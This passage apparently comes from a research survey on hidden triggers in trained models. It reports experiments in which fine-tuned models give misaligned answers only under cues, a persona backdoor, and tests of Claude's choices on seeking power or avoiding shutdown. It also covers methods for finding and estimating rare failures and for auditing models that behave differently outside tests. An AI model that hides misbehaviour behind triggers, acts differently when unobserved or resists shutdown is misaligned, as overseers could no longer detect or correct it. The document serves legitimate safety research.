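Researchers can study hidden triggers by training them into a model and checking whether ordinary tests reveal them. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues did this in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). Earlier work had found that training a language model on one narrow kind of harmful answer can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Dubiński and colleagues tested three common remedies for this, including mixing the harmful examples with harmless ones. They used some questions that somewhat resembled the harmful examples and some that did not.

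Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on data in which 20% of the examples gave dangerous advice on a single topic and the rest gave normal advice on similar topics. The trained model never gave a harmful or hostile answer to three standard questions. When the same questions were reworded to mention the topic, 1.4% to 8.7% of its answers were harmful or hostile. Its score on a standard test of truthfulness matched the original model's, so this test also failed to reveal the behavior.

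The difference was larger when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The "with cue" columns show how often the model gave misaligned answers when it was asked to format its answer like code, although the questions were unrelated to programming.

| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, with cue | GPT-4.1, with cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

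Without the cue, the rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture up to 90% insecure code. Training GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations reduced the problem much further, but the rate with the cue (0.41%) was still about ten times the rate without it.

One result corrects an earlier finding. The original study of this kind of spreading misbehavior included a comparison dataset in which users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, and models trained on it seemed well behaved. Dubiński and colleagues found the same on ordinary questions. But when they added wording about a class to the questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o.

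These triggers are less specific than a hidden password. Dubiński and colleagues chose the harmful data, but the models generalized from it to other subjects and to loosely related cues. In some experiments, the training examples included an instruction that excused the unwanted behavior. This largely suppressed the behavior in ordinary use, but similar instructions, and even ones with the opposite meaning, could bring it back.

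A trigger that works only some of the time needs a larger pool of inputs. If a share ε of inputs meets the condition and the system misbehaves on a share p of those, it misbehaves on a share ε · p of all inputs. If one input in a thousand meets the condition, about 3,000 inputs are enough when the system always misbehaves on those that do. At the 4.3% rate of one of the reworded questions, it takes about 70,000 inputs, and at 0.41% about 730,000.

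The experiments also suggest when comparing separately trained models would help. In one, Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on data that gave it the persona of Hitler, with an instruction intended to keep that persona out of ordinary use. The instruction worked in nine copies. When they gave those nine a different but loosely similar instruction, some never adopted the persona and others did so up to 90% of the time. Two such copies would often disagree, which would alert people. But with the exact instruction from training, the copies adopted the persona almost 100% of the time. Comparing them would reveal nothing, because they had all learned that trigger from the same data.

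### Are rules with exceptions too complicated to learn?

All of these researchers put the unwanted behavior into the training data themselves. Without that, a rare trigger might seem unlikely to arise, because training tends to favor simple rules, and "sort by animal, except in one odd case" is more complicated than "sort by animal". The insecure-code experiments fit this view. Dubiński and colleagues found that the comparison models, which were trained on secure code, gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the cue about teaching.

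A low probability for each exception doesn't guarantee a low probability of having one, because there are so many possible exceptions. Suppose each extra bit needed to describe a rule halves the chance that training produces it. A rule with an exception that takes 20 bits to describe is about a million times less likely than the plain rule. But there are about a million such exceptions, so together they could be as likely as the plain rule. Real networks need not follow this formula.

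Exceptions that arose in this haphazard way would be relatively easy to catch in use, because two separately trained systems would almost never share one and so would disagree when the trigger arrived. Exceptions that training produces repeatedly are more worrying, and these are likely to have a cause in the data.

Current language models learn unintended conditions from their data. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers assemble training data from separate collections, each meant to teach one behavior. If the examples in one collection share an incidental feature, such as formal wording, a model can learn that feature as the cue for the behavior. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it said this was incorrect and gave the correct answer as 5 + 8 = 13. Claude Opus 4.5 treated one user's message about a child locked in a room as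 a riddle.

Murray and colleagues used an automated search to find failures of this kind in models from several companies. They then wrote 20 rewordings of each prompt that had caused the clearest failures and sampled 100 responses to each rewording. In most of the experiments, the models still failed tens of percent of the time, so the failures were repeatable. For Tülu 3, whose training data is public, they traced many failures to patterns in particular collections within that data.

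A conditional rule may be the simplest one that fits data of this kind. The model has to learn when to refuse, when to write code and when to contradict the user, and a superficial cue can be easier to learn than the real reason. However, the failures were ordinary behaviors in the wrong context, not evidence that models acquire hidden aims. The search also looked specifically for failures, so its results do not show how rare the triggers are in normal use.

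How much complexity an exception adds also depends on what the system has already learned. A network with no concept of a test would have to learn one before it could behave differently outside tests. The models Li and colleagues studied can already recognize many tests, so a rule that treats tests differently may add little complexity. A scheming system could work out from a single aim when good behavior was useful, so it would not need to store a list of exceptions.

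Simplicity can even favor the proxy, because the intended goal may be the rule with the exception. The apple-collecting agent's intended goal was "prefer shields while there are monsters", and the proxy, "prefer shields always", dropped the condition. Similarly, designers may want an assistant to follow instructions except in a rare emergency. If the training data contain no emergencies, always following instructions fits the data equally well and is the simpler rule.

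## Can the missing inputs be generated or searched for?

Designers whose data contain no emergencies can generate examples of them. A trigger that is rare in ordinary use can be common among generated inputs. If a generator mixed the four cues independently, one picture in eight would trigger the outvote rule, so a pool of 3,000 would contain about 375 triggered pictures. If only one ordinary picture in ten thousand triggers the rule, a pool of 3,000 ordinary pictures has a 26% chance of containing at least one that does.

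The advantage shrinks as the trigger becomes more specific. If each yes/no cue is set independently with even odds, a trigger that requires 20 particular cues at once appears in about one input in a million, so a generated pool would need about three million inputs for a 95% chance of including it. Generating these inputs also requires changing one cue without changing the others, and training data in which the cues always agree contain no examples of such a change.

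### Pictures recombined by a diffusion model

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a generator could learn to separate the cues even when they all agree in its training pictures. Its method, DiffDiv, uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into new ones. DiffDiv trains this model on the pictures whose cues agree, generates 3,000 new pictures and uses them as the unlabeled pool.

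One of their datasets contained simple figures whose color, orientation, size and shape were perfectly correlated. The same was true of ethnicity, gender and age in a set of face photographs, and of pale skin and an oval face in another set.

The diffusion model's output depended on how long it had been trained. Early in training, it produced many new combinations of cues, but the pictures looked little like the data. Late in training, it reproduced the data almost perfectly, including the correlations between cues. In between, it produced recognizable pictures with new combinations, such as a heart in a color that no heart had in the training data. DiffDiv therefore relies on an imperfect generator, since one that copied the training distribution exactly would never produce a missing combination.

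Scimeca and colleagues then trained ensembles of 100 networks with five different rewards for disagreement. For comparison, they used pools of real pictures with mixed cues. The table shows the share of networks that followed a cue other than the dominant one, as a range across the five rewards.

| Dataset and dominant cue | No reward for disagreement | Real mixed pictures | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
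| Shapes (color) | 0% | 1% to 16% | 4% to 11% |
| Faces (ethnicity) | 0% | 6% to 38% | 2% to 23% |
| Faces (pale skin) | 0% | 0% to 14% | 0% to 9% |

Generated pictures partly substituted for real ones. But in the first dataset, most of the networks that abandoned color switched to size. With generated pictures, at most two networks in a hundred followed shape, and at most two followed orientation. Real mixed pictures did no better for either cue, so missing inputs were not the only obstacle. If the designers had wanted a network that followed shape, they would have had at most two candidates among a hundred networks, even with a good pool of pictures.

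Even those two may not have followed shape closely, because Scimeca and colleagues assigned each network to whichever cue it matched best. Many networks also stopped fitting the original data. Their average accuracy on it fell from 100% to between 76% and 92% when they trained with generated pictures, so some no longer counted as candidates.

The method also needed information that the generator did not supply. Scimeca and colleagues chose the strength of each reward by testing it on real pictures with mixed cues. Designers who lack such pictures could not choose it this way.

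### Which cues can a generator separate?

Suppose a generator learns to recombine the animal, background and lighting in the four-cue example, but always gives cows a watermark and never gives camels one. It can produce eight arrangements, six of which mix the cues. The 16,384 candidates then fall into 64 classes of 256, and candidates in the same class give the same answers on all eight arrangements. The animal rule and the watermark rule are in the same class.

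A text-to-image generator draws what people describe, so someone could ask it for a cow without a watermark, but only after thinking of the watermark as a possible cue. A generator can produce the missing combination deliberately only if a person or the generator itself already represents the cue as something separate.

A generated input can change a cue by accident, even if no person or network represents that cue. For example, Atanov and colleagues based one labeling on the greenness of a single pixel, which almost any redrawn picture could change. But accidental changes are unlikely to produce a trigger that needs many particular cues at once.

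People also have to be able to label the resulting input. A picture halfway between a cow and a camel may make the hypotheses disagree, but it has no correct label, so it can't rule out any proxy. If generated pictures share a distinctive texture, the hypotheses can also differ based on that texture, as they could with the white border described earlier.

### Blur, noise and varied simulators

Simple alterations to training inputs avoid the need for a generator. In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) chose blur after testing several alterations on five separately trained spiking networks, whose units communicate in pulses, that classify satellite images. The networks' average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 0.076 on clean images, 0.104 on images rotated by 90 degrees, 0.650 on noisy images and 0.752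 on strongly blurred ones. A measure of disagreement between the five rose from 0.023 on clean images to 0.288 on strongly blurred ones.

Anumasa and colleagues attached five heads to one frozen network and blurred each training image with 30% probability. They trained the heads to label clean images correctly and to disagree on blurred ones. Three such networks, with 15 heads in all, had about 38% fewer parameters than five complete networks and did at least as well at recognizing unfamiliar images from two other collections.

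Recognizing an unfamiliar image is easier than finding the intended goal, because the heads can disagree about the image even if none of them is right. Blur preserves the general layout of a scene, which is one reason Anumasa and colleagues preferred it to noise. In the four-cue example, blurring a picture of a cow on grass in daylight might erase the watermark, creating one of the 14 mixed arrangements. That would expose the watermark rule, but the animal and background rules would still give the same answer. Designers also know that a blurred cow is still a cow, so they could train every head to answer "yes" instead of rewarding disagreement.

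SED, the method from Rubinstein and colleagues, uses hard training photographs instead of altered inputs, but these photographs cannot contain a combination that the training set lacks.

Another approach places extra inputs near the edge of the training data. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, describe an earlier version, DENN, which can create these inputs by adding noise to training examples. On each extra input x, it penalizes a model f for matching a reference model g:

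penalty = exp(−(f(x) − g(x))² / 2δ²)

The penalty is 1 when the two outputs are equal, 0.61 when they differ by δ and 0.01 when they differ by 3δ, so moving them further apart gains little. This approach assumes that important differences between candidates begin just outside the training data. That is true in the toy problem, where the boundaries are straight lines and a small step from the training data can reach a region where they disagree. It is less plausible for photographs, since adding a little noise to a photo of a cow on grass does not turn the grass into sand.

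Danesh and colleagues adapted the idea to simulated robots by varying physical parameters such as mass instead of adding noise. They trained an ensemble to estimate future reward, encouraged uncertainty in the varied simulations, and gradually widened the range of parameters. They stopped when the ensemble's estimates agreed closely on a small dataset from the intended setting. If the estimates never agreed closely, they advised designers to reconsider the range or the data.

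This check can reveal that the simulations have missed something, but it needs some data from the real setting and cannot detect a mistake that the whole ensemble shares. In CoinRun, no amount of variation in gravity or enemy speed would separate "get the coin" from "move right". Designers would have to vary the coin's position.

### Searching for disagreement

Instead of generating many inputs, designers can search for one on which two hypotheses disagree strongly. They start with an ordinary input, try small changes and keep those that increase the disagreement.

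A search can find inputs that random sampling would almost never produce. Suppose one hypothesis follows the animal, and another does the same unless 20 other cues all contradict the animal. If the second hypothesis becomes slightly less confident with each contrary cue, a search can reach the trigger in 20 steps by changing one cue at a time. If its confidence stays the same until all 20 are present, as with a password, nothing guides the search, and finding the trigger could take about a million attempts.

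But the search can return only inputs on which the hypotheses disagree. For example, a search guided by the background and lighting rules will never find the pictures that expose the outvote rule, because those two rules agree on all of them. Even if an exhaustive search found no disagreement, the ensemble members could all be following the same proxy.

Designers could instead search jointly for an input and a new hypothesis that fits all existing labels but contradicts the current hypothesis on that input. In principle, this search could reach every candidate, not just those in the ensemble. But if the network can fit any labeling, almost every unlabeled input meets the requirement, as with CAL, so the search gives people no reason to label one input before another.

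Searches for unusual behavior in language models often look for a particular failure instead of disagreement. Murray and colleagues' automated search found misplaced behaviors this way. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that such searches can find failures too rare to matter in practice. The searches can also miss common failures by changing the wrong part of the input or stopping at a good example instead of finding the best one.

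Jones and colleagues also used forecasts to decide which model should write the search queries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote better ones, but Claude 3.5 Haiku could write at least ten times as many on the same budget. The forecasts were right about which model to use in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the more frequent winner. When the two results differed by more than a factor of a hundred, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

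### Forecasting from queries that almost fail

Most queries that seem safe after one try have a small chance of producing a bad answer. Jones and colleagues call this chance the elicitation probability and use it to forecast failures. They measure it for a few hundred queries and extrapolate from the ten highest values.

Let p be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that −log(−log p) rises in a straight line with log n when n is large, so −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. The table uses invented numbers in which −log p shrinks by a third each time.

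| Rarity of the query | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 in a million | 6.5% | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested this on queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In most tests, the behavior was producing one particular sentence of instructions, because calculating the probability of a given sentence takes little compute. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), compared with about 250 (2.4 powers of ten) for a simpler method. The forecast was within a factor of ten in 72% of cases and too low in 34%.

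They also forecast the chance that at least one of up to 500,000 answers would contain the sentence. Forecasts based on 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten. This chance could be high even when no single query was likely to produce the sentence.

In another test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, under many different instructions about its role. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of five percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points when the bad choice had stayed below 50% under every instruction in the evaluation, the case where designers most need a forecast.

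These forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the tested ones and that the rarest queries continue the trend. A proxy with a sharp trigger breaks the second assumption. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains a phrase that always produces the behavior, and none of the 1,000 tested queries contains it. The ten highest values then come from ordinary queries, so the forecast is the same as it would be without the trigger. But there is a 59% chance that at least one of the next 90,000 queries contains the phrase.

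### Estimating one rare output

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied failures rare enough that sampling would probably miss them. Wu and Hilton estimated how often small language models with one, two or four layers would choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). The inputs came from eight sources of random text, such as Spanish words or pieces of Python code.

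The chosen tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured these probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per source, then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. They searched for inputs that made the token more likely, sampled mainly from those, and corrected for the unequal sampling. If an input was 1,000 times as common in the new sample as in the original source, each occurrence counted as a thousandth of one. Importance sampling gave the best estimates in Wu and Hilton's tests, but it depends on the search finding some inputs that produce the token.

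Wu and Hilton's scoring formula could not handle estimates of zero, and many of the raw estimates were zero. They therefore adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which designers would not have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a score that allows zeros. For the rarest tokens, the input searches often found nothing and gave an estimate of zero. This is the most dangerous error for a designer, who could not tell it apart from a safe result.

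Wu and Hilton suggest using such estimates against deceptive alignment. Designers would define a source of inputs broad enough to give every possible real input some probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic output. But a source that broad makes each trigger extremely rare. If all 48,262 tokens in the models' vocabulary are equally likely, a particular two-token phrase in a fixed position has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. A three-token phrase has a probability of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁵, about a hundred thousand times rarer than anything in the tests.

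Newer methods apply importance sampling to whole answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely each query is to produce a harmful answer. According to Parulekar and Liu, the method samples from deliberately unsafe versions of the model and corrects for the difference.

Angell and colleagues then used these estimates to forecast the risk from unseen queries. They had 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions and put 30% of the 7,725 queries in the evaluation set. If they split the queries individually, as their description suggests, the chance that a given question had no paraphrase in that set was about one in 7,500. Almost all the unseen queries were therefore rewordings of questions they had already measured, which made the test much easier than one with unfamiliar triggers.

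### Estimates without an input

Some of the methods examine the network's internals and don't need an input that produces the rare output. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), from Wu and Hilton, records the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally) just before the output. It splits each recording into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so about 65,000 real recordings give 4.3 billion artificial ones. QLD estimates the probability of the rare output token as the share of these that would produce it.

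QLD treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be. Parulekar and Liu found that it tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. For example, 30 steps, each with a probability of one half, have a combined probability of about one in a billion. At each step, the method discards the activations furthest from producing the token, copies the rest, and varies the copies.

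This method's estimates centered more closely on the true probabilities, but its errors varied more from token to token. When Parulekar and Liu penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better because it usually overestimated, a bias that designers worried about a catastrophe might prefer.

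Activations that produce the token may not correspond to any real text, so a method could count a failure that can never happen. Parulekar and Liu call this a fundamental limitation and recommend checking the results against actual inputs. They also note that nobody knows whether their findings hold for large models, since they used the same small models as Wu and Hilton.

An estimate can be possible even when a search is hopeless. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is designed to be practically impossible to reverse. No practical search could find an input with a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Parulekar and Liu also describe a 2026 method from Wilson Wu and colleagues that follows probabilities through a network without sampling any inputs. It can outperform sampling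 even for rare events, but so far it applies only to wide, untrained networks with random weights.

All these methods require designers to specify the bad output in advance, which is easy for a single token but may not be for a wrong goal. Wu and Hilton suggest having another language model judge the output, for example by asking it whether a piece of code contains bugs. This could cover a broad class of failures, but designers would still get only a probability, not a description of the trigger.

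### Can auditors read the condition directly?

An audit of a network's internals would be more useful if it revealed the condition that triggers an exception. Auditors can find such a condition in a small decision tree by reading the tree. A tree for the outvote rule shows that the answer changes when background, lighting and watermark all contradict the animal, even if no such picture exists. People would still have to judge whether the exception was wrong, since the intended goal may also contain exceptions.

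Auditors usually need examples to learn what a neural network's internal activations mean. The probing method of Roger and colleagues, for instance, needed examples of failed tampering. Without such examples, a part of the network that detects the trigger might stay inactive on every available input, and auditors could mistake it for a part that does nothing.

Auditors might have a better chance when a trigger depends on a concept that also appears in ordinary data. If a model behaves differently outside tests, they could use the test and real-use records that Li and colleagues collected to find activations associated with being tested. They could then change those activations and see whether the model's answers change. Parulekar and Liu cite several studies that altered a model's behavior by shifting its activations in a chosen direction, so the second step is feasible for some behaviors.

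Such an audit would need no input from outside a test, but the auditors would have to suspect that the model's behavior depended on being tested and check that the altered activations resembled those in real use. If the records from tests and real use also differed in writing style, the auditors might change the model's response to style and learn nothing about how it behaves outside tests.
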